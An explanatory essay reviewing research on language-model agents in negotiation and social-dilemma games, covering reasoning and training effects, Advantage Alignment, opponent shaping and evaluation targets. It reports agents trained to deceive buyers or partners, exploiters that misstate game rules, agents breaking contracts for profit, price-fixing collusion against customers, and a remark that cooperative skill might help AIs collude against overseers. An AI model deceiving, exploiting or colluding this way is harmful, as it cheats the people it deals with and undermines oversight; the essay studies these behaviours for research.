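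Later work with stronger training methods did produce tougher bargainers. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to maximize its own profit as a buyer, a seller or both. Training the buyer moved prices in its favour by 45% of the available surplus when the buyer knew the seller's limit but the seller didn't know the buyer's. In one version, training the seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money.

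The trained agents also became less honest, as judged by another model. When neither side knew the other's limit, buyers trusted sellers' claims slightly more after training. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a single model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals than before, and the pair's total gains fell by up to 14% of the surplus. In this case, training made the agents more selfish and worse partners, with no sign that it made them harder to deceive.

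*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found a similar pattern in marketing. Training models to win over simulated customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. These models became more competitive, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone could exploit them.

Training on purely competitive games might teach a model to treat every partner as an opponent, but there seem to be no direct tests of this. In *MARSHAL* (2025), a model trained on tic-tac-toe also improved at a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, probably because it had become better at planning its turns. Since Hanabi players share a score, the result doesn't show whether the model would take advantage of a partner whose interests differed from its own.

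### Reasoning and post-training

Several studies have found that models cooperate less when they reason before acting. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public goods game in which four players could each contribute to a pot that was doubled and shared equally. Each point contributed returned only half a point to the contributor. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it went through 15 reasoning steps. The next table compares models with and without built-in reasoning:

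| | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 96% | 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version** | 100% | 2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1** | 23% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking** | 99% | 93% |

The reasoning models withheld contributions before anyone had taken advantage of them. OpenAI's o1 was also less willing than GPT-4o to pay to punish a player that had treated someone else unfairly (59% of trials compared with 98%). An agent hardened to deter exploiters would probably punish at least as often as GPT-4o. The reasoning models' behavior looks like selfishness or a better grasp of what earns the most in a single round, though the results on punishment varied between developers.

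Li and Shirado also had groups of four agents play ten rounds without knowing how long the game would last. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but every additional o1 reduced the group's total. A user comparing the two models within a mixed group would therefore prefer o1, even though all-GPT-4o groups earned far more.

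In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds and could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. Four models without built-in reasoning contributed on average between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens, while the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. But one reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning settings, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

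Although o3-mini contributed more at the high setting, its payoffs fell from 43.7 tokens per round at the low setting to 37.0, below the 40 each agent would have received if nobody had contributed. One likely reason is punishment, which costs the punisher one token and the target three. Relative to rewards, o3-mini punished four times as much at the high setting as at the low one. An agent that contributes more can therefore still be a worse partner if it enforces cooperation too harshly.

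The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may also reduce cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open models at three stages: after initial training on text, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds against one another. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the raw models cooperated in about 54% of decisions and the final versions in about 10%. Showing the players 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 11 percentage points in the final models, averaged over six games, but by only about one point in the raw models.

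The raw models' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma stayed between 53% and 54% however much it benefited the others, so they may have been choosing almost at random, and these rates aren't good evidence that they were good partners. Training may have taught the models to respond to payoffs, or to cooperate less with partners that had defected. The games involved only copies of the same model, so they can't show whether the final models would be harder to exploit.

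The wording of a game also affects how much models cooperate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperated nearly all the time when the two moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but chose a mixture of both when they were called "Circle" and "Square". A change in cooperation after training may therefore partly reflect a change in how the model reacts to familiar words.

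Greater capability doesn't have to make a model less cooperative. Affonso found that 25 models behaved similarly in competitive games but cooperated in 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) of decisions, and that capability benchmarks didn't predict how often a model cooperated. Google's newest models cooperated until the final round, when their partners could no longer punish them, and then always defected, so they were cooperating only while it benefited them. Anthropic's leading models cooperated in 57% of final rounds.

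### The missing experiment

Current agents can be both hard to exploit and poor partners. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language agents made contracts as customers or suppliers and then decided whether to honour them. When a partner broke a contract, the agents retaliated in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as suppliers, broke contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games and earned more by doing so. The study doesn't compare agents before and after hardening, so it can't show whether what made these agents hard to exploit also made them break contracts.

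Few studies, if any, have tested the same language agent in a mixed-motive setting before and after hardening, with both exploiters and well-meaning partners. An experiment could start with one model negotiating orders like the copper and aluminium one. Researchers would instruct one version to be more suspicious, train a second against hostile partners only, and train a third against a mix of hostile and honest partners. They would give a fourth the same amount of training with honest partners only, to show how much of any change came from practice at negotiating.

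Every version would then face the same types of partners, including new exploiters trained against that version. Some of the honest partners should make mistakes, some should follow a different norm of fairness, and some should make true statements that sound like typical lies. The partners should also include one that believes everything, because an agent that has merely become selfish will take advantage of it.

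The researchers would record how much each version loses to exploiters and how much it and its honest partners gain together, counting failed negotiations as well as completed deals. They would need far more games than the 36 per condition in the laboratory experiment. If hardening reduced agreement with honest partners from 90% to 80%, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 percentage points with 36 negotiations per version, so they couldn't tell the drop from chance. With 400 per version, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

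## Can training produce agents that both cooperate and resist exploitation?

The closest work to this experiment trained language agents for both goals at once, instead of making an existing agent harder to exploit. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on three repeated games. They then paired the trained agents with copies of themselves, unconditional cooperators, greedy agents and new agents trained to exploit them.

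### Three games

The simplest game was ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The researchers called the moves A and B and left out the game's name, so the models couldn't simply repeat text about the game from their training data.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in every round. An item is worth either 1 or 10 to each player, and both players see all the values. They can't talk, and each requests a number of hats, books and balls. If the requests for an item add up to ten or fewer, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get shares of that item in proportion to their requests.

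Trust-and-Split, the third game, uses the same rule to divide ten coins, but each player has private information and can send one message. Suppose Alice holds scissors and Bob holds paper, and neither can see the other's hand. Scissors beat paper, so each coin is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob. If both describe their hands truthfully, Alice can ask for all ten coins and Bob for none, which gives Alice 100 points and Bob nothing. If Bob also asks for ten, they get five coins each, so Bob gains 5 points and Alice loses 50.

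Bob could also claim to hold rock, which beats scissors. If Alice believes him and asks for nothing, he gets all ten coins, worth 10 points to him. After each round, both players see both hands and both requests, so Alice can respond to the lie in the next round.

Over many rounds, each player has the winning hand about half the time. Two players who always leave the coins to whoever values them more average 50 points each per round. Two players who always ask for all ten coins average 27.5. This is also the security value, because an agent that always asks for all ten gets at least 50 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one.

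### Why ordinary training ends in greed

Piche and colleagues first trained language models with a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a model plays against itself and each copy is rewarded for its own points. Earlier work had shown that small neural networks trained this way usually end up defecting. Language models start out more cooperative, which might have prevented this, but the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all became greedy in all three games. Some of the Qwen models cooperated for a while in the two splitting games before becoming greedy.

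The losing hand in Trust-and-Split shows why. Whatever Alice does, Bob gets at least as many coins by asking for more. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if it earned the agent more than usual, so Bob's training takes into account the 5 points he gains but not the 50 Alice loses. Alice's loss would matter to Bob if she retaliated in later rounds, but she doesn't do so reliably at the start of training. Each copy also treats the other's current behaviour as fixed, so it isn't rewarded for teaching its partner to cooperate. Once both are greedy, a copy that asks for less loses 5 points and gets nothing in return.

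The trained agents still described their hands honestly, but then asked for all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, since their partners ignored what they were told.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of Gemma 2 models with 2 billion parameters and also got constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, where both players do worst if neither gives way, each pair settled on one player always giving way. Ordinary training may therefore lead to mutual greed mainly where greed is the safe choice, as it is in Trust-and-Split. Greed is not safe in most real negotiations, where two agents that both demand everything get no deal.

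### Rewarding the total makes agents easy to exploit

In Trust-and-Split, rewarding each agent for the sum of both players' points produced cooperative but exploitable agents. They averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum, but 17.5 against greedy agents, which averaged 50.6.

An agent trained to maximize the two players' total points has little reason to retaliate. When Alice has the winning hand and asks for ten coins, the total is 100 points if Bob gives way and 55 if he doesn't, so Bob should give way even if Alice took half of his coins in the last round. Retaliation could still raise the total if it taught Alice to behave better, but the agent trains with another cooperator, which has no bad behavior to correct.

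The trained cooperators did even worse than this reasoning suggests. An agent that gave way when the coins were worth less to it and asked for everything when they were worth more would average 25 against a greedy partner. The trained cooperators averaged only 17.5, so they must sometimes have asked for too little when the coins were worth more to them.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also rewarded one agent for the sum of both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. That agent learned to cooperate while its partner defected.

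### Teaching an agent to reciprocate

Opponent shaping is a family of training methods that take into account how an agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns. The first was LOLA, which Stastny and colleagues used in the repeated supplier game. The computing resources LOLA needs grow with the square of the number of parameters, so it is impractical for language models with billions of them.

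Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived a much cheaper method. It uses each player's advantage, which is how much more the player earned from a given round onwards than it would normally expect to. Let *A*ₜ be the agent's advantage in round *t* and *B*ₜ the partner's. Ordinary training makes the agent's action in round *t* more or less likely in proportion to *A*ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

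*A*ₜ + βγ × *B*ₜ × (γ*A*ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …)

The first term is the ordinary one, so the agent still cares about its own payoff. The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far, with recent rounds counting most because the discount factor γ is below 1. *B*ₜ measures how good the present round is for the partner. The number β sets how much the added term counts, and its effect depends on the signs of the other two factors:

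| | Action helps the partner | Action hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Game has gone well for the agent** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Game has gone badly for the agent** | Less likely | More likely |

This is a form of reciprocity. Suppose giving way in Trust-and-Split has an advantage of −0.05 for the agent and 0.5 for its partner, with points divided by 100 as in the experiment. Ordinary training would make the agent less likely to give way. Piche and colleagues set β to 2 and γ to 0.96 in this game. If the sum in brackets is 0.2, the whole expression is −0.05 + 2 × 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.14, so the agent becomes more likely to give way. If the sum is −0.2, the expression is about −0.24, and the agent becomes much less likely to give way.

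The added term comes from assuming that the partner learns to maximize its own payoff and chooses actions more often the more it expects to gain from them. An agent can then encourage a helpful action by making sure the partner does well afterwards. The term rewards the agent for treating its partner well after rounds that went well for the agent, and for treating it badly after rounds that went badly.

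Duque and colleagues prove that the added term has no effect when both players are already in a Nash equilibrium. This keeps training from disturbing a good equilibrium, but it also means the method gives two thoroughly greedy agents no push towards cooperation, because mutual greed is an equilibrium too.

### Adapting the method to language models

Calculating an advantage requires an estimate of what a player would normally earn. Many reinforcement-learning systems train a second network to provide this estimate, but that often works poorly with language models. Another approach is to replay the game many times from each point, but the number of replays grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

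Piche and colleagues instead compare each game with others that use the same random deals. If an agent earns 300, 260, 240 and 250 points from round 3 onwards in four games with identical hands, the last three games average 250, so its advantage in the first is 50. The comparison is rough because the players may have treated each other differently in the first two rounds, but it removes the effect of luck with the hands.

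The researchers also keep a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. The agent plays half of its training games with partners from this buffer and the rest with its current version. This variety is meant to stop the agent from getting stuck in mutual defection. The old versions take little storage because training changes only a small add-on to the model, about 0.1% of its size.

The buffer isn't enough by itself. When Piche and colleagues kept it but set β, the strength of the added term, to zero, the agents didn't learn to cooperate in any of three runs. Agents also become greedy if β is above zero but too low. If it is too high, an agent can increase the added term by doing badly itself, since multiplying two negative advantages gives a positive number. The researchers settled on a β of 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split. A developer would presumably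 have to tune it again for a new kind of negotiation.

### How the trained agents played

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to play tit-for-tat. They cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperate, and lost only the first round to an agent that always defects. In Split No-Comm, they achieved about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation. The first version of the paper compared their strategy in that game to grim trigger, because one defection could set off lasting retaliation. In an example from the latest version, the agent retaliates for only two rounds and then cooperates again.

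The next table shows the average points per round that each row's agent earns in Trust-and-Split when it plays each column's agent. "Aligned" agents were trained with Advantage Alignment.

| | Greedy | Cooperator | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| **Cooperator** | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| **Aligned** | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Aligned agents lose very little to greedy ones. They average 26.2, only 1.3 below the security value, whereas cooperators fall 10 below it. A greedy agent gets 2.5 points more from an aligned agent than from another greedy one. It would gain exactly that much if the aligned agent gave way in a tenth of the rounds where the aligned agent had the losing hand. We would expect about that rate from an agent that cooperates in the first of ten rounds and then retaliates.

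Being greedy doesn't help against an aligned agent either. An aligned agent's partner gets 41.6 if it is also aligned, 37.1 if it always cooperates and 30.0 if it is greedy. Two aligned agents are therefore in equilibrium among these three kinds of agent. Two greedy agents are also in equilibrium, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The results with willing partners are less impressive. Two aligned agents average 8.3 points less than two unconditional cooperators. Aligned agents also take advantage of unconditional cooperators, who average 12.8 points less than they would with another cooperator. The aligned agents still average 5 points less than they would by cooperating fully.

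Much of this may be due to failed training runs. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split produced greedy agents. If the averages include those two runs, and their agents played like the other greedy agents, then the six successful agents averaged about 46 with copies and about 43 with cooperators, who got about 44. They would still have wasted some of the possible gains, but they wouldn't have taken more than their share.

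A developer could identify failed runs by their low scores in self-play and discard them. In these runs, the probabilities that the models used to generate text gradually drifted from those used in training. The updates then got worse, and the models began to ignore the required answer format. Better engineering might fix this, although training also failed with Olmo 3, a model from another family.

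### Training new exploiters

Fixed greedy agents are a weak test, so Piche and colleagues also trained new agents against frozen opponents. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. It also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, after about 150 training steps.

In both cases, the exploiter learned to misstate which hand beats which. The larger models accepted its claims, although anyone who knows rock-paper-scissors could have spotted the error. GPT-OSS-120B was running at its lowest reasoning setting, and a higher one might have protected it better. In one example, it reasoned about arithmetic rather than about whether its partner might be lying.

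When the researchers trained new agents against six frozen aligned agents, the new agents learned to cooperate. This is good evidence that the deviation gain is low, because the new agents were free to look for any strategy that would earn them more. The result also meets a further demand from *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), that an agent be able to induce cooperation from a partner that would otherwise defect.

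But the test has some weaknesses. The six aligned agents were the ones that had learned to cooperate, so the result doesn't apply to the failed runs. Each exploiter trained for about 12 hours, compared with about 56 hours for the one that faced GPT-OSS-120B, though the larger model was probably also slower to run. Each exploiter was rewarded for its own points, so the test doesn't measure the security shortfall, and Piche and colleagues don't offer a worst-case guarantee.

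### What the three games leave out

In Trust-and-Split, both players learn after every round whether the other lied, but firm A in the purchasing example may never find out whether firm B's production line would have stopped. An agent that learned to reciprocate when every lie was revealed might be much easier to deceive in a negotiation where most lies stay hidden.

The games also give players no reason to disagree about fairness. Each player is equally likely to have the winning hand, so leaving the coins to whoever values them more gives the highest sum, product and minimum of the players' payoffs in the long run. An aligned agent that has played only such games has no reason to learn what to do when a well-meaning partner follows a different norm.

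The published averages also don't show whether the aligned agents forgave accidental defections, or how much they lost with partners that sometimes erred. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy request gains the player with the losing hand only 5 points and reduces the other player's score by 50. Even occasional retaliation would deter such requests, so an agent could forgive far more than generous tit-for-tat can in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

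All three games have only two players, so an agent can punish a defector without hurting anyone else. Duque and colleagues tested the original method in a larger group, using a network much smaller than a language model. Seven players harvested apples that grow back only if some are left nearby. Five were copies of the trained agent and two were exploiters that took as much as they could. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a heavily trained exploiter, the copies scored 1.63, while no other method exceeded 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The copies kept more of the apple bushes alive despite the exploiters, but the score doesn't measure how much the exploiters gained from the copies' restraint.

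In example games from a small-network version of the item-splitting game, the aligned agents started out greedy and gradually became more cooperative. This works with a copy of the same agent, but a grim-trigger partner would never cooperate again after the greedy first round.

### Shaping a partner that is still learning

Garcia Segura and colleagues used a different form of opponent shaping, called ShapeLLM, which needs neither the partner's payoffs nor a model of how the partner learns. A "shaper" and an ordinary learner play five episodes of 20 rounds each. The learner updates after every episode, but the shaper updates only after all five, so training rewards the shaper for how it has changed the learner. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of each outcome.

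In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1 point each per round. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner 0.10, so the learner had come to cooperate almost constantly with a partner that almost always defected. The shaper cooperated a lot at first, then cut back to a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally stopped almost entirely.

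The same method can also produce cooperation. In the stag hunt, 90% of pairs of ordinary learners settled for smaller prey, and the learners averaged 1.30 points each, while a shaper and a learner averaged 3.96 each. A shaper also produced mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only when the researchers gave it a bonus for that outcome. Shaping makes an agent better at getting what it is rewarded for, whether that is exploitation or cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether shapers could exploit learners and cooperate with them, but not whether shapers could be exploited themselves.

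Their results also point to a danger for aligned agents that keep learning. If a company keeps training its purchasing agent on its own negotiations, a supplier's agent might gradually teach it to give way, even if it started out playing tit-for-tat. Piche and colleagues stopped training their agents before exposing them to exploiters, so their tests don't address this danger. So far, researchers have shown it only with a very small model that chose between two moves and couldn't send messages.

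### Training with varied partners

Another approach is to train an agent with such varied partners that it has to work out which kind it is facing. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and small sequence models rather than language models. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program. The program's probability of cooperating depended on what both players had done in the previous round, and these probabilities were chosen at random. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had.

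The agents learned to cooperate with one another. When the researchers removed the simple programs, or told each agent who its partner was, the agents learned to defect. Cooperation therefore depended both on having varied partners and on having to infer each partner's strategy from its moves.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, which build on *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). First, agents trained against the simple programs learn to adapt to their partner during a game. Second, this makes them exploitable. When they froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. Third, when two extortionate agents play each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating.

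The agents learn to cooperate because each can be exploited, so this approach does not clearly avoid the trade-off. The final agents may no longer be exploitable, since they also trained against other learning agents. But an exploiter was trained only against the early, adaptive agents, so the results show that the method produces cooperation but not that it produces resistance to exploitation.

### Training to bargain and training to be careful

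Bargaining studies often test for cooperation or resistance to exploitation, but not both. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a buyer trained to get low prices faced sellers that begged, insulted it or refused nearly every offer. The trained buyer scored 0.70 with the begging seller and 0.50 with the insulting one, while GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting scored 0.38 and 0.13. The trained buyer resisted pressure better, but the two sides bargained only over price, so every dollar the buyer saved was one the seller lost. The scores therefore don't show whether the buyer would find a trade that benefits both.

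Reinforcement learning can also make an agent too willing to agree. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that imitating example negotiations made agents selective about deals, but reinforcement learning then biased them towards closing deals.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train agents to be careful without assuming that every partner is hostile. During training, each agent plays against an adversary that tries to lower its payoff but pays a penalty for behaving differently from the agent's real partner. With a very high penalty, this is ordinary training, while with no penalty the agent learns to maximize its security value. An intermediate penalty prepares the agent for plausible lapses by its partner.

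Qu and colleagues found that this made agents better partners in tasks with a shared goal. In one test, pairs of language models debated maths problems and succeeded only if both ended with the right answer. The success rate of one pair of Qwen models rose from 71.0% with ordinary training to 84.8%, and the other five pairs improved by about 2 to 4 percentage points. The agents also did better with an untrained Llama model, so the benefit wasn't limited to partners trained in the same way.

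Caution helps in these tasks because the agent can make up for a partner that doesn't do its part. Suppose two agents each get 1 point if at least one of them does a job, and an agent that does the job loses 0.4 points. An agent does best by doing nothing if it is sure its partner will do the job, but it does better by doing the job itself if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its partner won't.

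In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the safe choice is not to cooperate, so the same training could make agents less cooperative in those games. Qu and colleagues didn't test language agents with a partner that could profit at the agents' expense, so their results don't show whether a moderate penalty would prevent this.

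## Which measure should training and evaluation aim at?

Every training method in the previous section depended on the choice of reward. In Trust-and-Split, rewarding agents for their own points made them greedy, and rewarding them for the total made them easy to exploit. Developers face the same choice when they decide which test scores matter. They could aim for low worst-case exploitability, high joint welfare, or cooperative robustness, which is the ability to reach good outcomes with many kinds of well-meaning partners.

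### Loyalty to the user

A firm that hires a purchasing manager expects the manager to look after its money, and it will expect the same of an agent. If firm A's agent gives up four pallets of copper to a liar, A bears the loss, though it never agreed to subsidize anyone. On this view, an agent's first duty is to keep others from taking advantage of whoever it serves.

A weakness in a language model also matters more than the same weakness in a person, because every copy of the model has it. Suppose a trick gains a seller $5 per order. It earns $60 a year from a person who places 12 orders a year, which hardly justifies the effort of finding it, but $5 million from a model that places a million orders. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, similarly warns that a model's errors can repeat across many conversations. On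 the other hand, a developer that finds the weakness can fix every copy at once.

Developers also have a commercial reason, since customers may abandon an agent that loses. Tewolde and colleagues' simulation assumes that users gradually move to the models that earn more. But people in Anthropic's classifieds market hardly noticed when a weaker model got them worse prices, so this pressure may apply only to losses that users can see.

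The main objection to this target is that an agent can get a perfect worst-case score by always defecting, or by always halving the order. Supporters can reply that they would use the target only to rule strategies out, then choose the remaining strategy that earns most with willing partners. Tit-for-tat would pass this test, but if players make rare mistakes, two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 instead of 3. Insisting on perfect safety would therefore still lose each user a quarter of what they would earn from full cooperation.

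### Counting both sides' gains

Baumann describes high joint welfare as the goal of cooperative AI. Mutual defection leaves both users worse off than mutual cooperation. A developer may also have customers on both sides of a negotiation. Anthropic's constitution mentions that Claude may negotiate with another instance of Claude. Anything one instance gains at the other's expense then comes from another Anthropic customer, and both customers lose out when the instances miss a deal that would have benefited both.

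However, joint welfare can be higher when an agent lets a partner exploit it. In the Trust-and-Split results from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, a cooperator and a greedy agent earned a total of 68.1 points per round. An aligned agent, which had learned to reciprocate, and a greedy agent earned only 56.2. Both the sum and the product of the two payoffs rank the cooperator higher, although it earned much less for its own user than the aligned agent did. Only the minimum of the two payoffs ranks the aligned agent higher.

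Someone who cares about joint welfare can answer that welfare should be measured across the whole population rather than in a single pair of agents. If people gain by deploying exploiters, more will do so, and the population's welfare will fall. This is a good answer, but even a developer who cares only about welfare then has to measure how much exploiters gain.

### Agents that meet strangers

Most deployed agents will deal with partners that somebody else trained or instructed. An agent may do well with its own copies because they share habits that strangers lack. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) illustrates this problem using a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must reach a target through individual contributions or risk a loss. Suppose six players need 60 points and each plans to pay exactly 10. Copies of such an agent always succeed, but if one stranger pays 9 at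 the end, the group misses the target. The paper concludes that cooperation in self-play may be only a default response to the prompt, and that it doesn't show whether an agent adapts to its partners.

Language models may have less trouble cooperating with unfamiliar partners than earlier agents did. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points in the card game Hanabi and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. When one Grok agent joined a team of o4-mini agents, the team scored between those two averages. Older reinforcement-learning agents typically did much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. But the result is preliminary, and Hanabi gives players no reason to exploit each other or argue about fairness.

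When partners do disagree about fairness, cooperative robustness makes an agent more exploitable, because anything it concedes to a partner with another norm also rewards partners that merely hold out, as the supplier game showed. A developer can limit this by deciding in advance how much the agent may concede, for example by letting it accept a coin toss between the two suppliers but not give way completely. The robustness score also depends on which partners the evaluator picks, so a good score with ten variants of the same polite model doesn't show that the agent can work with unfamiliar partners.

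### Deterrence as a cooperative skill

Mukobi and colleagues treat the ability to punish defectors as part of cooperation. In the simplified version of their Diplomacy game, players earn more points the earlier they all disarm. If everybody waits until the last winter, nobody has time to attack a disarmed neighbour. Disarming sooner gives a better outcome but requires more deterrence, because peace then depends on the threat of joint retaliation.

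Dafoe and colleagues make the same point with legal contracts, which let each side agree to be punished if it breaks its word. On this view, safety and welfare conflict less than they seem to, because the threat of punishment that protects an agent also gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

This argument doesn't cover every kind of safety. Deterrence lowers a partner's gain from exploitation, but it can increase the agent's own security shortfall, as it did when LAFF stood up to bullies in Chicken.

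The skills that deter exploiters can also be used to exploit others. Dafoe and colleagues note that an agent that understands its partner's needs can also find that partner's weak points, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. They argue that coercive skills tend to cancel out when both sides improve, as when two chess players train, while cooperative skills add up. This argument is less reassuring when one side has a much stronger model than the other.

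### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Two agents can also cooperate against a third party, as Andon Labs' price-fixing agents did. Suppose two sellers' agents agree to raise the price of a part from $10 to $12. Each part costs $8 to make, and sales fall from 100 to 80. The sellers' combined profit rises from $200 to $320. Customers pay $160 more for the 80 parts they still buy and lose about another $20 in value by not buying the other 20. A welfare score that counts only the sellers rises by $120, while one that also counts the customers falls by about $60.

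Dafoe and colleagues give other examples, such as bidders who rig an auction and students who share answers in an exam. They still expect large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. That expectation doesn't cover cases where sellers have skilled agents and their customers have none. Mukobi and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems more cooperative without also helping them collude against the people who oversee them.

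In a test that counts the customers' payoff, an agent that refuses to join the price agreement or undercuts it should score higher than one that keeps to it.

### How many exploiters does the agent meet?

The best target also depends on an agent's partners. Suppose a share *q* of them always defect and the rest are copies of the agent. When mistakes are rare, generous tit-for-tat that forgives a third of defections earns 0.75 more per round with a copy than strict tit-for-tat does, and 1/3 less with a defector. It comes out ahead as long as

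0.75 × (1 − *q*) > *q*/3, which means *q* < 9/13, or about 69%.

The result is the same if the willing partners play strict tit-for-tat, because one forgiving player is enough to end a cycle of retaliation. But if the partners already forgive, a strict agent also averages about 3 and loses nothing to defectors. Each developer would then prefer that other developers' agents do the forgiving.

A moderately forgiving agent often does better than either a strict one or one that forgives a third of defections. If 1% of moves are mistakes, an agent that forgives one defection in ten does better than both when between about 20% and 87% of partners are defectors. The more forgiving agent does best below that range, and the strict one does best above it.

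The same method works for Trust-and-Split. A pure cooperator earns 17.5 points with a greedy agent and an aligned agent earns 26.2, a difference of 8.7. The next table shows how large the share of greedy partners has to be before the aligned agent does better overall:

| The other partners are | Cooperator earns with them | Aligned agent earns with them | Aligned agent is ahead when greedy partners exceed |
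|---|---|---|---|
| **Copies of the agent** | 49.9 | 41.6 | 49% |
| **Cooperators** | 49.9 | 44.9 | 36% |
| **Aligned agents** | 37.1 | 41.6 | 0% |

These figures are rough because two of the eight training runs failed. If those two had played like other greedy agents and a developer discarded them, the 49% would fall to about 30%.

The calculations also assume that the share of exploiters stays fixed. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy agent earns more than a cooperator in any mixture of the two. The advantage is only 0.7 points when greedy agents are rare, but it grows as they spread. If users switch to whatever earns more, a market of cooperators will eventually become greedy. A developer who chose the cooperator because only 10% of partners were greedy might therefore help to increase that share. By contrast, a greedy agent earns more than an aligned agent only if about 90% of the market is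 already greedy.

Forgiveness has a similar limit in the prisoner's dilemma. Once constant defectors make up over two thirds of the population, they earn more than agents that forgive a third of defections, but they never earn more than strict tit-for-tat players. Market rules also matter. In the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues, users' switching favoured cooperation when there were contracts or mediators.

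### A report card

A developer can test for each of these failings separately. The table gives the long-run scores of four simple strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. The first three columns show average payoffs per round when no mistakes occur. The wary partner defects in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move.

| | With the worst partner | With a copy | With a wary partner | Points a pair of copies loses after one mistake |
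|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-defect** | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| **Always-cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 per round until the next mistake |
| **Generous tit-for-tat (forgives a third)** | 0.67 | 3 | 3 | 3 on average |

The four columns together show what is wrong with each strategy.

For a language agent, the tests need more work:

- **Exploitation.** Evaluators should report how much the agent lost to a newly trained exploiter, how much the exploiter gained and how long the search took.
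- **Self-play.** They should report the lower of the two payoffs as well as the sum, and count anyone outside the deal who is affected.
- **Varied partners.** The partners should come from different developers and include some with other norms of fairness. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* also recommends changing the incentives, to check that the agent stops contributing when a contribution would be wasted.
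- **Recovery.** The evaluators could have a carrier deliver late through no fault of the partner, and measure how much trade the pair loses before it returns to normal. They should then have the partner delay on purpose, because an agent that ignores every delay would also seem to recover well.

For larger groups, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that developers could run before release. The researchers formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from collective and selfish strategies that a model had produced, with 200 random draws for each mixture. They propose that groups with a collective majority should at least achieve good welfare. Ideally, welfare should also decline gradually as the selfish share grows.

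### A weighted sum or a limit?

Training usually needs a single objective, so a developer has to combine these scores. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents in mixed-motive settings as balancing self-interest and collective welfare, with a parameter that sets the weight of each.

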